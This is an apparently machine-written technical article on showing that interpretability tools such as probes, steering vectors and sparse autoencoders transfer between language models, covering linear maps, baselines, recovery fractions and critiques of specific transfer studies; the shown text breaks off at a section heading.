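# Baselines and controls for showing that an interpretability tool works on a second model

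## What it means for an interpretability tool to work on a second model

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network. It often produces tools, such as a detector for some property of the model's internal state or a vector that pushes the model towards a certain kind of answer. Researchers make each tool for one particular model, which takes a lot of work. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) point out in *Atlas-Alignment* that interpreting a new model from scratch typically means running billions of tokens of text through it, then labelling and validating the results. Researchers would therefore like to take a finished tool from the model it was made for (the source model) and use it on another (the target model).

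Whether a transferred tool works on the second model depends heavily on what the tool is for and what one compares it with.

### Activations and four tools

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and after each layer the model holds a long list of numbers for that token, called its activation. All the language models discussed here are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to these numbers instead of overwriting them. The running total is called the residual stream. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines it at a given layer as the token's input embedding plus the outputs of all attention blocks (which move information between tokens) and feed-forward blocks (which process each token separately) up to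 that point. The length of the list is the model's width, which is 4,096 in Llama-2-7B. Each activation in that model is therefore a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and much of interpretability consists of finding useful directions in such spaces.

A linear probe uses a direction $w$ to detect a property from a model's activations. Its score for an activation $h$ is the weighted sum $h \cdot w$, possibly plus a constant. Researchers fit the weights to examples with known labels, such as true and false answers. The name goes back at least to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A good probe gives higher scores to examples with the property when tested on texts not used to fit it. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it; guessing gives 0.5. A bad result is harder to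 interpret, because the information may be present in a form that no weighted sum recovers, a caution found in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

A steering vector is used to change a model's behaviour. The standard method is to average the activations over texts that have a property and subtract the average over texts that lack it. Adding a multiple of this mean difference to the activations while the model runs should push its output towards the property. Any sufficiently large push changes the output somehow, so Sadeghi and Becker compare vectors at strengths that produce equal side effects, which they measure as the shift in next-token probabilities on unrelated sentences.

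A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a very long list, called a dictionary. The formula $f = \sigma(hW_e + b_e)$ gives the strength of each entry, with most strengths at zero, and $fW_d + b_d$ rebuilds the activation. Many entries respond to something a person can name, such as chess terminology, and once someone has labelled them, a researcher can search the model for a concept. To work on a second model, the dictionary must rebuild that model's activations accurately, and the labels must still be right.

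A circuit score measures how much some behaviour depends on each component of the model, such as an attention head. Ablation measures this dependence by replacing the component's output with its average and recording the damage. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the same effect with less compute, but the estimate can be poor. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports correlations between estimated and measured effects ranging from −0.63 to 0.59 across five training runs of a tiny transformer. A transferred circuit score works if it identifies the components whose removal damages the target model.

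Whether a tool works depends on what it is used for. A probe only has to predict well, but a steering vector has to change the model's behavior, however well it predicts.

### Why the target model needs a map

A direction made of 4,096 numbers does not fit a model whose activations have 512. Equal widths would not solve the problem either, because the orientation of the space is largely arbitrary. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, give the argument. Take a trained network, multiply its activations at one layer by an invertible matrix, and build the inverse of that matrix into the blocks that follow. Every output stays the same, yet every direction at that layer now has different coordinates. (The normalisation steps in real transformers narrow the freedom to rotations and an overall change of scale, which is still a lot of freedom.)

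McCann saw the consequence in nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open model, trained from different random starting points. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations less accurately than always guessing their mean would. After a single fitted rotation, its explained variance came within 0.025 of what it reached on the copy it was trained on. The axes are not entirely arbitrary, though. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), the models' own axes matched the target features better than randomly rotated axes did, but far worse than the best rotation did.

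To find a map, researchers pass the same texts through both models and collect pairs of activations. Different models may split a text into different tokens, so the pairs need some common unit: Sadeghi and Becker take the last token of each text, Puri and colleagues the largest value each coordinate reaches anywhere in the sequence. The usual form of the map is affine,

$$h_B = h_A P + b,$$

where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are row vectors from the source and target models, $P$ is a matrix with as many rows as the source is wide and as many columns as the target is wide, and $b$ is a fixed offset. Ordinary least squares chooses $P$ and $b$ to minimise the sum of squared errors $\|h_B - h_A P - b\|^2$ over the pairs. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda\|P\|^2$ on large entries.

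The penalty matters more than it may seem to. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work out what regression does along each principal direction of the activations (directions chosen so that the coordinates are uncorrelated). For a single output and $n$ examples, the weight on a direction is

$$\frac{\text{covariance with the output}}{\text{variance along the direction} + \lambda/n}.$$

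With $\lambda = 0$, the denominator is close to zero for any direction along which the activations barely vary, so a small accidental covariance produces a very large weight. Ridge keeps the denominator from falling below $\lambda/n$. Emneby and colleagues derive the formula for probes, but it also applies to maps because each column of $P$ is a regression of the same kind.

Orthogonal Procrustes is the stricter alternative, which finds the best rotation, allowing reflections. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) subtracts the mean from each set of activations, then finds the matrix $R$ that minimises $\|XR - Y\|$ subject to $R^\top R = I$, where the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the paired activations. The solution is $R = UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $X^\top Y$. This map preserves all lengths and angles, so it cannot stretch a weak direction into a strong one.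 *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) requires the two models to have the same width. Murphy and Brostow, and Sadeghi and Becker, handle unequal widths by rotating only within as many dimensions as the narrower model has.

Murphy and Brostow measured how much is lost by restricting the map between models to a rotation. For each of 300 words, they took the direction that most raises a model's tendency to produce that word. They mapped these directions from one model to the other in 56 ordered pairs of language models and recorded how pushing the target model along each one changed the probabilities of some 2,500 other words. In the middle layers, these changes correlated with those produced by the target model's own direction at 0.78 when the map was a rotation and 0.85 when it was a ridge map. Most of the ridge map's advantage came from rescaling individual axes.

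### Carrying a vector and carrying a probe

A steering vector is a displacement. If the source activation moves from $h_A$ to $h_A + v$, the mapped activation moves by

$$(h_A + v)P + b - (h_A P + b) = vP.$$

The offset cancels, so transferring the vector only requires applying $P$ and rescaling the result to suit the target model. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) moves steering vectors this way.

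A probe is a rule for turning activations into scores, so a natural way to transfer it is to keep it unchanged and map the target model's activations into the source space. This requires fitting a second map in the opposite direction, $h_A \approx h_B Q + c$. The score is then $h_B Q w + c w$, with $w$ as a column. Since the constant $cw$ shifts all scores equally, this amounts to using the direction $Qw$ directly in the target model. Chen and colleagues transfer whole sparse autoencoders similarly, by mapping activations down, applying the dictionary and mapping back up. For circuit scores, the map is between the two models' lists of scores instead.

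Using the wrong rule can ruin a transfer that would otherwise succeed. Sadeghi and Becker carried probes for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Into Gemma, probes carried backwards as described kept 86 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probe. When Sadeghi and Becker pushed the same probes forward through $P$, as if they were steering vectors, they kept between −10 and 17%. Someone who had tried only that version would have concluded that the models do not share the concept. (For a rotation between spaces of equal width the two rules coincide, because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose.)

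### The floor, the native reference and the recovery fraction

Suppose a transferred probe reaches an AUROC of 0.88. That is a poor result if a probe made on the target model reaches 0.99, and an empty one if random directions also reach 0.88. A transfer claim therefore needs at least three numbers: the score $T$ of the transferred tool, the score $N$ of a native tool of the same kind made directly on the target model (the native reference), and the score $F$ of a control from which the supposedly transferred information has been removed (the floor). Comparisons of this shape are older than transfer research; the framework in *Probing Classifiers* (2021) already has a place for a baseline and for a "skyline", or upper bound. The recovery fraction puts the three numbers together:

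$$\text{recovery fraction} = \frac{T - F}{N - F}.$$

Murphy and Brostow transferred word vectors from language models into the text conditioning of SDXL, an image generator, so that a prompt for one object would produce a picture of another. The new object appeared in 55% of the images, compared with 89% for SDXL's own vectors and at most 0.2% for the controls. The recovery fraction is $(55 - 0.2)/(89 - 0.2)$, or about 0.62.

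Subtracting the floor hardly changes the result there, because the floor is almost zero, but it makes a large difference for a probe. If the native AUROC is 0.96, a transferred probe that guesses at random has a plain ratio of 0.52, which could be mistaken for half a success. Subtracting the floor of 0.5 gives a recovery fraction of 0.

The fraction becomes unstable when $N$ and $F$ are close together. In the SDXL case, an error of one percentage point in $T$ changes the result by about 0.01. If the native tool scored 5% and the floor 3%, the same error would change it by 0.5. Sadeghi and Becker's results show a similar problem when they divide the steering effects of two directions within Gemma, layer by layer. In the middle of the network, the mean-difference direction raised the log-likelihood margin of true answers over false ones by 0.594. At two late layers, it raised the margin by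 only 0.027 and 0.030, while the other direction lowered it by 0.022 and 0.028. The effects at these layers differ by only a few hundredths, but their ratios of about −0.8 and −0.9 look like a large reversal. For their transfer results, Sadeghi and Becker withhold the ratio unless the native probe reaches an AUROC of at least 0.6, or the native steering effect is distinguishable from zero. This rule is sensible, and reporting the raw scores beside the fraction also helps.

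The fraction of its performance that a probe keeps after transfer also depends on the scale of the score. AUROC flattens out near 1, so a probe can become much worse at separating two classes with only a small drop in AUROC. Across all their pairs, Sadeghi and Becker found that transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC, but only 65 to 79% of the distance between the two classes, measured in units of the classes' spread.

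A transferred direction can also outperform the native reference. A direction part-way between a probe and a mean difference, transferred from Gemma to Qwen, steered sentiment 1.20 times as strongly as Qwen's own mean difference. Qwen's own direction of that intermediate kind reached 1.42, so the transferred direction probably did better more because the reference was weak than because it came from Gemma.

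### Predicting a property and controlling it

The score may measure either statistical or causal agreement. Statistical agreement means that the transferred tool predicts, classifies or reconstructs correctly on the target model while the model runs undisturbed. Causal agreement means that intervening with the tool changes the target model's behaviour in the same way as intervening with a working native tool. Emneby and colleagues show, within single models, that statistical agreement can be very poor evidence of causal agreement.

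Among probes fitted to Llama-2-7B's activations to predict the birth year of named people, the least-squares probe had the lowest prediction error, 0.07 on a scale where always guessing the average gives 1. A ridge probe, with its penalty chosen for its effect under intervention, had an error of 0.25. The intervention test was to run the model on a person born in one decade, replace the activation's component along the probe direction with its value for a person born in another decade, and check whether the model's answer moved to the second decade. The squared error was 7.1 with the ridge direction and 6.4 with a direction trained specifically to make such interventions succeed. With the least-squares direction it was 13.7, the same as with no intervention, so the model does not appear to use the direction that best predicts birth year.

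Emneby and colleagues fitted and scored these probes on the same 8,000 prompts, so some of that predictive accuracy is surely due to overfitting. Their other test case, a small transformer, addresses most of this concern because they could enumerate every input sequence up to length eight, which leaves no sampling noise to fit. The least-squares probe again predicted best, but its intervention error was roughly a hundred times that of the ridge probe. The formula for regression weights suggests why. Without a penalty, the probe's weight concentrates on directions where the activations hardly vary, and where a weak correlation is enough for prediction.

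A direction can also steer a concept that it barely detects. Sadeghi and Becker found that in Gemma, the mean difference for truthfulness steers truthfulness but detects it with an AUROC of only 0.60.

The gap between probing and steering persists when vectors are transferred between models. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of native performance, while transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the native steering effect. The mean differences kept less than the corresponding probe in 11 of 12 comparisons (9 of 12 on the stricter scale). The map between models may cause some of the loss. A transferred vector's similarity to the native vector is weak evidence for or against a steering effect. Two sentiment vectors transferred into Gemma pointed no closer to Gemma's own vector than typical vectors made from scrambled labels, yet they achieved about 70% of its effect. For this reason, *Cross-Lingual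 Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) tests geometric fit and steering separately. It first fits a rotation, which matched sentences across separately trained models with about 98% accuracy, and then inserts the rotated activations into the other model.

### Rival explanations for a good score

A tool transferred to a second model can score well for reasons unrelated to anything the two models share, and each reason needs its own control.

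The task may be so easy that a much simpler method does as well, in which case the transferred tool's success shows little about the target model's internals. Sadeghi and Becker give an example from within single models. A probe distinguished wrong trivia answers that a model gives consistently from wrong answers that vary between attempts. But it did no better than the entropy (the spread of probabilities) of the first answer token in any of the three models, and anyone can compute that entropy from the output.

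Any perturbation of a model might produce the same effect as the chosen one. In the same experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards saying that they did not know. On the unstable wrong answers, this raised abstentions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Random directions with the same side effect raised them by 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of the effect comes from the chosen direction. Steering also corrected 11, 3 and 3% of the errors for which the model had a right answer within reach, but random directions corrected 6, 6 and 9%, so the apparent benefit disappears.

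The random-direction control also changes how to read the transfer results. Sadeghi and Becker report that vectors carried between models reached 30 to 79% of the native gain in abstentions, but they don't subtract the gain a random direction produces. In Qwen, a random direction alone reaches 9 of 30 points, or 30%, which matches the low end of that range.

A flexible map may produce a positive result by itself. Between two models of width 4,096, the matrix $P$ has nearly 17 million entries, and even a rotation has over 8 million free parameters. Research on probes has long faced the same problem. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that a sufficiently expressive probe, given enough training data, can memorise arbitrary tasks whatever model it is trained on. A map fitted on examples of the property under test is close to a new probe trained on the target model. Sadeghi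 and Becker avoid this by fitting their maps on neutral text without labels. Murphy and Brostow also fit a map of the same form to shuffled pairs, in which each word's vector in one model is matched with the wrong word's vector in the other. The correlation fell from 0.78 under the true rotation to zero or below with the shuffled pairs.

The last rival explanation for a tool's success is overlap between the fitting and test inputs. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a direction fitted on 16 examples produced the intended result in every intervention on those examples and in 69% of interventions on new ones. The obvious remedy is to hold out data, which can be done more or less strictly. Puri and colleagues fit on 500,000 sequences and test on 500,000 others from the same collection. Murphy and Brostow make sure that no test word shares a stem with a fitting word, because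 fitting a map on a plural is nearly the same as fitting it on the singular.

Neither precaution shows what happens on a different kind of text. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a map from Llama to Qwen on neutral sentences. It explained 56% of the variance on held-out sentences of the same kind, and 16% on the question-and-answer texts they used to test truthfulness.

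## Probes and steering vectors moved between small and large models of one family

Transfer should be easiest between two models that differ mainly in size. Chen and colleagues tested three such pairs: Pythia 70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma-2 2B and 9B. The models in each pair were trained on much the same data and split text into the same tokens, so every token yields a matched pair of activations. The published version of their paper, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), concludes that transferred probes and steering vectors "can effectively recover ground truth performance". Their detailed results support this for some tools and some inputs, but for others the transfer fails almost completely.

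### Two maps fitted together

Write $U(h_A) = h_A P + b$ for the map up from the small model to the large one, and $D(h_B) = h_B Q + c$ for the map down. Chen and colleagues fit both at once by minimising

$$\text{MSE}(U(h_A), h_B) + \text{MSE}(D(h_B), h_A) + \alpha\,\text{MSE}(D(U(h_A)), h_A) + \alpha\,\text{MSE}(U(D(h_B)), h_B),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error over tokens. The first two terms measure how well each map predicts the other model's activations. The last two measure how much an activation changes when it goes to the other model's space and back. Without them the maps would be two separate regressions, which is how Sadeghi and Becker fit theirs. Two maps between spaces of different widths can't be exact inverses of each other, but the penalty (with $\alpha = 1$) brings them as close as the widths allow.

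The training text was 180,000 samples of OpenWebText, a collection of mostly English web pages, with all special tokens masked out. For each pair, they fixed a layer in the small model and then chose the layer in the large model whose activations were most linearly related to those of the fixed layer.

One can test such a map directly by running the first layers of one model, mapping the activations into the other model, finishing the computation there, and measuring the next-token loss (lower is better). GPT-2 small has a loss of 3.07 by itself and 3.08 when its activations continue in GPT-2 medium, whose own loss is 2.77. Chen and colleagues take results like this one to mean that the weaker model is the bottleneck. That explanation fits GPT-2 but not Gemma. When activations from the 2B model continue in the 9B model, the loss is 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the 2B model alone and 2.36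 for the 9B model alone. The joined model gives the correct next token about 2.5 times less probability than the 9B model does (in the geometric mean), and it would be better to use the 2B model without the map. Mapping in the other direction raises the loss less, to 2.73 when 9B activations continue in the 2B model.

### Turning a source autoencoder into one for the target

The source autoencoder computes $\sigma(xW_e + b_e)W_d + b_d$. Its input is now an activation $h$ of the large model, mapped down, so substituting $x = hQ + c$ gives the strengths of the dictionary entries:

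$$f = \sigma\big((hQ + c)W_e + b_e\big) = \sigma\big(h(QW_e) + (cW_e + b_e)\big).$$

Mapping the reconstruction up gives

$$(fW_d + b_d)P + b = f(W_dP) + (b_dP + b).$$

This has exactly the form of an autoencoder for the large model, with weights

$$W_e' = QW_e,\quad b_e' = cW_e + b_e,\quad W_d' = W_dP,\quad b_d' = b_dP + b.$$

Only the two maps need training. Each entry in the old dictionary keeps its number in the new one, so its label can be reused. The derivation requires every step outside $\sigma$ to be affine. Published autoencoders for GPT-2 normalise their input first, which breaks this condition, so Chen and colleagues trained their own.

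The paper describes the transferred autoencoders as better than random but certainly worse than ones fully trained on the target, and gives as an example a fraction of unexplained variance of "0.21 to 0.42 in Gemma 2B to 9B". (A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and always guessing the mean scores 1.) According to the appendix, 0.21 is the source autoencoder's score on its own 2B model, and 0.42 is the transferred autoencoder's score on the 9B model. The paper gives no native or random score for the 9B model alongside these numbers, so they are not enough to calculate a recovery fraction for Gemma.

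For Pythia, the transferred autoencoder can at least be compared roughly with autoencoders trained from scratch on the 160M model. It explains 48% of the variance in that model's activations, while the ones trained from scratch explained around 90%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because they could use 64 active entries per token and the transferred one used 16, but the gap is wide. The transferred autoencoder does much better than guessing the mean, but it is still a poor choice for anyone who needs an accurate account of the 160M model's activations.

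The difference in width causes part of the shortfall. For Gemma, $Q$ has 2,304 columns, the width of the 2B model, so $QW_e$ has a rank of at most 2,304 however many entries the dictionary has. The 9B model has a width of 3,584. Any change $u$ to its activation with $uQ = 0$ leaves every dictionary entry unchanged, and such changes fill a space of at least 1,280 dimensions. The decoder's reconstructions likewise all lie in an affine subspace of at most 2,304 dimensions. Every linear map from a narrower to a wider model has this problem, and more fitting data doesn't remove it. A linear map from a wider to a narrower model can reach the target's whole space.

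Chen and colleagues offer the rank limit as a partial explanation, and their own figures allow a check on how large a part it plays. An activation that goes from the large model down to the small one and back up passes through the same narrow space, but without any autoencoder. The increase in next-token loss from this round trip can be set against the increase from the transferred autoencoder:

| Pair | Source autoencoder on source model | Transferred autoencoder on target model | Round trip alone on target model |
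|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M to 160M | 0.36 | 2.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2 2B to 9B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

For Gemma, the losses from the narrow space and the autoencoder's ordinary errors together come to about 0.80, close to the observed 0.85, though this is only a rough guide because losses don't strictly add. In the other two pairs, the round trip alone does almost no damage but the transferred autoencoder still does a lot, so the rank limit can't be the main cause. A more likely cause is that the autoencoder receives activations unlike those it was trained on. The penalty trains the two maps to undo each other, and they can do this by storing the large model's information along directions that the small model hardly uses. The map up would recover that information, but an autoencoder made for the small model would have no dictionary entries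 for it.

The transferred autoencoder is more useful as a starting point for training. When Chen and colleagues continued training it on Pythia 160M, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% less computation than an autoencoder started from random weights, including the computation used to fit the maps. The random start is the right baseline for the claim that transfer saves computation, but it is a weaker test of their explanation, which is that the transferred autoencoder doesn't have to relearn shared features. Training might also be faster from any dictionary whose directions lie where the target's activations vary most. Ruling this out would require a control that starts from shuffled or random maps with the same property. They did find that the transferred directions rotate less during training than random ones, which favours their explanation.

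### Which dictionary entries survive

A single reconstruction score doesn't measure how well individual entries carry over, so Chen and colleagues also scored each entry separately. For each token, they multiplied the entry's strength by how much it directly favours the actual next token, then correlated these products between the source and target models. For this test, they did include a random map. Most entries scored far above it, although some had correlations near zero or negative.

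To see which kinds of entry transfer, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences with the same grammar but different content. They classed an entry as structural if it was active in every version of a sentence (one such entry responds to nouns after "the"), and as semantic otherwise (one responds to geometric concepts). Structural entries transferred fairly consistently, while semantic entries tended to transfer either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because structural entries are active more often and so account for more of the variance. Preserving them therefore does more to reduce the squared error that the map is fitted to minimise. If so, whatever is rare in the text used to fit the map should transfer worst.

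They acknowledge that all of this is statistical agreement. They also tested the effect of one entry from GPT-2 small, which makes a later attention head attend to the first token of the text, as heads tend to do when they have nothing else to contribute. In GPT-2 medium, they found a head on which the transferred entry had the same effect, since removing the entry's contribution reduced attention to the first token. The entry had the opposite effect on another head. GPT-2 medium has more than 200 heads after the layer in question, so finding one that shows the same effect is rather weak evidence that the entry kept its role.

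In other work, single directions have also been easier to transfer than tools that must account for the whole activation. In *VERS* (2026), a direction from Qwen3 1.7B shortened reasoning and reduced the number of paragraphs expressing doubt in every larger Qwen3 model tested, up to 235 billion parameters, with the strength tuned separately for each model. *VERS* also transferred a tool that describes an activation in words and rebuilds it from the description. The tool explained 63% of the variance on the 1.7B model but only 33 to 39% on two larger ones.

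### Reusing a probe and retraining one

A probe needs only a small part of what an autoencoder has to reconstruct. For their probe experiment, Chen and colleagues used eight datasets, each with a yes-or-no property to detect. On the source model, they ranked the dictionary entries by how much their average strength differed between positive and negative examples, kept the top $k$ (from 1 to 50), and trained a probe on those entries alone. They then compared six ways of classifying examples from the activations of the target model, Pythia 160M:

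- the transferred probe, with its entries and weights unchanged
- the same transferred entries with a probe retrained on the target model
- the top entries of a native autoencoder
- random entries
- a dense probe, which uses the whole activation, trained on the target model
- a dense probe trained on Pythia 70M and reused unchanged

On average, the unchanged sparse probe clearly beat random entries, but it failed on the datasets about programming code and about languages. With retraining, the transferred entries almost matched the native ones at every value of $k$, and the failures on code and languages disappeared. The reused dense probe performed almost as well as the native one. Transfer between the two GPT-2 models gave similar results.

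The unchanged probe's result tests whether the probe itself transfers, while the retrained probe's result tests whether the transferred entries contain the information in a form that a new probe can use. Chen and colleagues fitted the maps on web text without labels, so the unchanged probe has learned nothing about the property from the target model. It can succeed only if the map lines up the property's directions in the two models and preserves scale well enough for the old cut-off to work. The retrained probe has seen labelled examples from the target model, so if it succeeds, the resulting tool is partly native to that model.

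Suppose an entry has strength 2 on positive examples and 0 on negative ones in the source model, so the probe sets its cut-off at 1. In the target model, the map shrinks the positive strength to 0.8. The unchanged probe now labels every example negative and gets half of a balanced test set right, which is no better than chance. A retrained probe moves the cut-off to 0.4 and gets everything right. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, would be perfect throughout. Chen and colleagues report accuracy, so the failures on code and languages could come from a misplaced cut-off, or the weights on the entries could be wrong for the target model. Reporting AUROC for the unchanged probe would help distinguish these explanations.

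Each version also needs its own control. A retrained probe can extract some signal from almost any 50 entries, so random entries are a sensible control for it. The matching control for the unchanged probe is the same frozen probe applied after a random or shuffled map, which the probe experiment lacks. This omission matters least for the dense result, because the probe reaches nearly native accuracy without any labelled examples from the target model, which is hard to explain unless the map carried the property across.

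### Steering the response language

The steering experiment is a test of causal agreement: can a vector from one Gemma model make the other answer English prompts in, say, Dutch? Chen and colleagues took parallel texts from EuroParl, the proceedings of the European Parliament, for English and 20 other languages. The steering vector $v$ for a language is the mean difference between text in that language and text in English, scaled to length 1. To steer, they replace the activation's component along $v$ with $\bar z$, the average component on text in the desired language:

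$$h' = h + (\bar z - h \cdot v)\,v.$$

They also rescale each transferred vector to length 1, then measure $\bar z$ again in the target model. This requires text in the desired language from the target model, which could also have been used to compute a native vector. The experiment is therefore more a test of whether directions correspond between the models than evidence that transfer saves work.

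They ran 163 prompts for each language and counted the responses that a language detector assigned to the desired one. Without steering, this was 0 or 1% everywhere. With steering, the percentages for twelve of the languages, and the means over all 20, were:

| Language | 9B, native | 9B, from 2B | 2B, native | 2B, from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 | 81 | 79 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 | 74 | 69 |
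| French | 9 | 69 | 83 | 77 |
| Portuguese | 9 | 62 | 76 | 63 |
| Italian | 7 | 56 | 69 | 60 |
| Dutch | 9 | 53 | 67 | 64 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 | 69 | 48 |
| Danish | 65 | 14 | 42 | 25 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 | 85 | 48 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| Romanian | 0 | 1 | 40 | 9 |
| Latvian | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Mean of 20 | 32 | 22 | 54 | 29 |

Vectors moved from a larger model to the 2B model keep 54% of the native effect on average, but hardly any language is close to that figure. Six languages keep between 83% and 98%, and nine keep 15% or less.

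The mean is even more misleading in the other direction, where it makes upward transfer look better than downward transfer. Vectors moved up to the 9B model keep 71% of the native effect over all 20 languages, but only 34% when French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese are excluded. In those four languages the native vector almost fails, while the transferred vector produces the right language in 53 to 69% of responses, so they raise the transferred mean without raising the native one.

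To show the spread between languages, Chen and colleagues plot the ratio of transferred to native performance, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. The plot has one peak at each end, and they correctly conclude that transfer works well for some languages and poorly for others, but the clipped ratios don't show why a language is at either end. French on the 9B model has a ratio of nearly 8, which becomes 1. German has almost the same clipped ratio, 0.98, although its native vector works and the French one doesn't. Romanian also gets a 1, because the formula assigns 1 to any positive number divided by zero, and a single response in Romanian out of 163 is enough for that. Latvian scores 0 with both the native and transferred vectors, and the formula defines 0/0 as 0, so a language with no native effect to recover counts as a failed transfer. On the 9B model, every language with a clipped ratio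 of exactly 1 has a native vector that scores below 10%.

Reporting each language separately avoids this problem. The report gives a recovery fraction only where the native vector clearly beats the floor, and the text states how many languages fall into each of the remaining cases. On the 9B model, the native vector is useful (17% or more) in eleven languages. The transferred vector recovers nearly all of the effect in German, 0.86 of it in Spanish, 0.39 in Swedish, 0.22 in Danish, and at most 0.06 in the other seven. In four more languages, the transferred vector works but the native one barely does, and in the last five, neither works.

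In the four odd cases, the likely cause is a weak native reference, as it was when a sentiment direction from Gemma outperformed Qwen's own. The 9B model can be steered into French. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) switched the output language of Gemma models of both sizes by changing one autoencoder feature, with success rates of up to 90% across four languages that included French. The 9B model's own French vector also seems to point in a useful direction, because it makes the 2B model answer in French 77% of the time after being mapped down. So the problem is probably how the 9B model responds to that vector at that strength. Perhaps the vector has a harmful component outside the space the two models share, and the mapping removes it. Whatever the reason, the native vector's 9% is a poor estimate of what a native tool can do, and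 the transferred vector's lead over it shouldn't count as evidence for the transfer.

Chen and colleagues find that transfer works better for languages that are more common in OpenWebText. Transfer to the other languages may fail because the models know them less well, or because the map was fitted on little text in them and so handles them badly. The results for Greek favour the second explanation. The native vector produces Greek in 85% of responses on the small model and 87% on the large one, so both models can be steered into it, but the vector carried from small to large produces Greek in only 4%. Fitting the map on text balanced across the 20 languages would test this explanation directly.

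### Steering without a random direction

Chen and colleagues compared no steering, the native vector and the transferred vector, but did not include a random vector of the same norm. How much this omission matters depends on the behaviour being measured. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) measured accuracy on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. Vectors for the correct language reached 65.87, and random vectors of the same length reached 62.43. A model can still solve mathematics problems under many kinds of disturbance, so the steered model's score means little without a random-vector score for comparison.

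Answering an English prompt in Portuguese, by contrast, almost never happens by accident. The experiment also contains a kind of control. If every vector merely made the 9B model stop answering in English, the mix of languages would be the same each time, and the shares of answers in each vector's target language could add up to at most 100%. For German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Italian and Dutch, those shares add up to 392% with the transferred vectors. The vectors' directions must therefore account for most of the effect in these six languages, and it is fair to say that the transferred vectors cause the intended behaviour there.

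The same argument doesn't apply to small effects such as the 14% for Danish. Steering strongly enough can produce garbled text that a language detector may still label as some language, and without a random-direction control we can't tell how often that happens. The scores also don't measure the quality of responses in the right language.

For a fair comparison, a random direction has to move each activation as far as the transferred vector does. All the vectors have length 1, but steering moves an activation by $|\bar z - h \cdot v|$, which depends on the direction. French and English text have nearly the same average component along a typical random direction. Measuring $\bar z$ afresh for that direction would therefore move the activations towards a value typical of both languages, often by very little, and the control would fail because the push was weak.

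### Format instructions

Chen and colleagues also tried to transfer vectors for instructions about the form of an answer, such as the use of capital letters. They fitted a new map between the chat versions of the two Gemma models and checked whether responses followed the instruction when the prompt didn't mention it. The results were weaker, and no transferred vector did better than the native one, though some matched it. Vectors for capital letters transferred most easily. From the small model to the large one, transferred vectors mostly failed even where the native vectors worked well.

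Chen and colleagues suspect that the map is at fault. They computed these vectors at the last token of the prompt, where the chat format places special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and the text used to fit the map contained no such markers. This explanation is plausible, and it resembles the failure on rare languages, but the vectors themselves could also be the problem. Some instructions had only about ten pairs of examples, so their vectors must have been noisy before transfer, and the confidence intervals are wide. Fitting a map on chat-formatted text, which they list as future work, would help to decide between the two explanations.

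## Concept labels translated into models from other families

Transferring concept labels between model families is harder than within one, because the models' tokens, training data and architecture usually differ. Puri and colleagues tried to transfer a whole labelled dictionary between families. They started with a published autoencoder for layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B, whose 16,384 entries already had automated labels. The targets were GPT-2, three sizes of Qwen 2.5, Ministral 8B and three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. All the steering scores below come from two of the Llama versions, the base model and the instruction-tuned one.

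### From a label to a steering vector

For each of 500,000 short texts, they paired the highest strength of every dictionary entry with the highest value of every target coordinate, and they fitted a map to these pairs. The map is a matrix $T$ with one row per target coordinate and one column per dictionary entry. It has no offset, and $T^\top$ is the matrix $P$ in the notation used so far. For the Procrustes version, they scaled each text's list of activations to length 1 and required $TT^\top = I$.

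A concept query $q$ is a list with one number per dictionary entry. For "dogs and cats", Puri and colleagues put a 1 at four entries whose labels fit and a 0 everywhere else. An embedding model can instead choose the entries by matching a typed phrase to the labels. A third method is to run texts already known to be about the concept through Gemma and average each entry's strength across them.

Translating the query gives

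$$s = \hat T\,\frac{q}{\|q\|},$$

where $\hat T$ is $T$ with each row scaled to length 1. Each number in $s$ is therefore the cosine similarity between the query and one target coordinate's row. The highest numbers point to the target's own neurons for the concept. With a query for dreams, for example, one of the top neurons in Llama's third layer responded to a sentence about dreams that feel real.

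The whole list $s$ also serves as a steering vector:

$$a' = (a + \lambda s)\,\frac{\|a\|}{\|a + \lambda s\|}.$$

The fraction restores the activation's original length, so steering changes only its direction. How far the activation turns depends on the length of $s$ as well as on $\lambda$. If the activation has length 10 and $s$ is perpendicular to it with length 1, $\lambda = 10$ turns the activation by 45 degrees and $\lambda = 50$ turns it by 79. If $s$ has length 0.2, the same settings turn it by 11 and 45 degrees. Comparing two vectors at the same $\lambda$ therefore means little unless they have the same length.

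### Native, translated and random vectors

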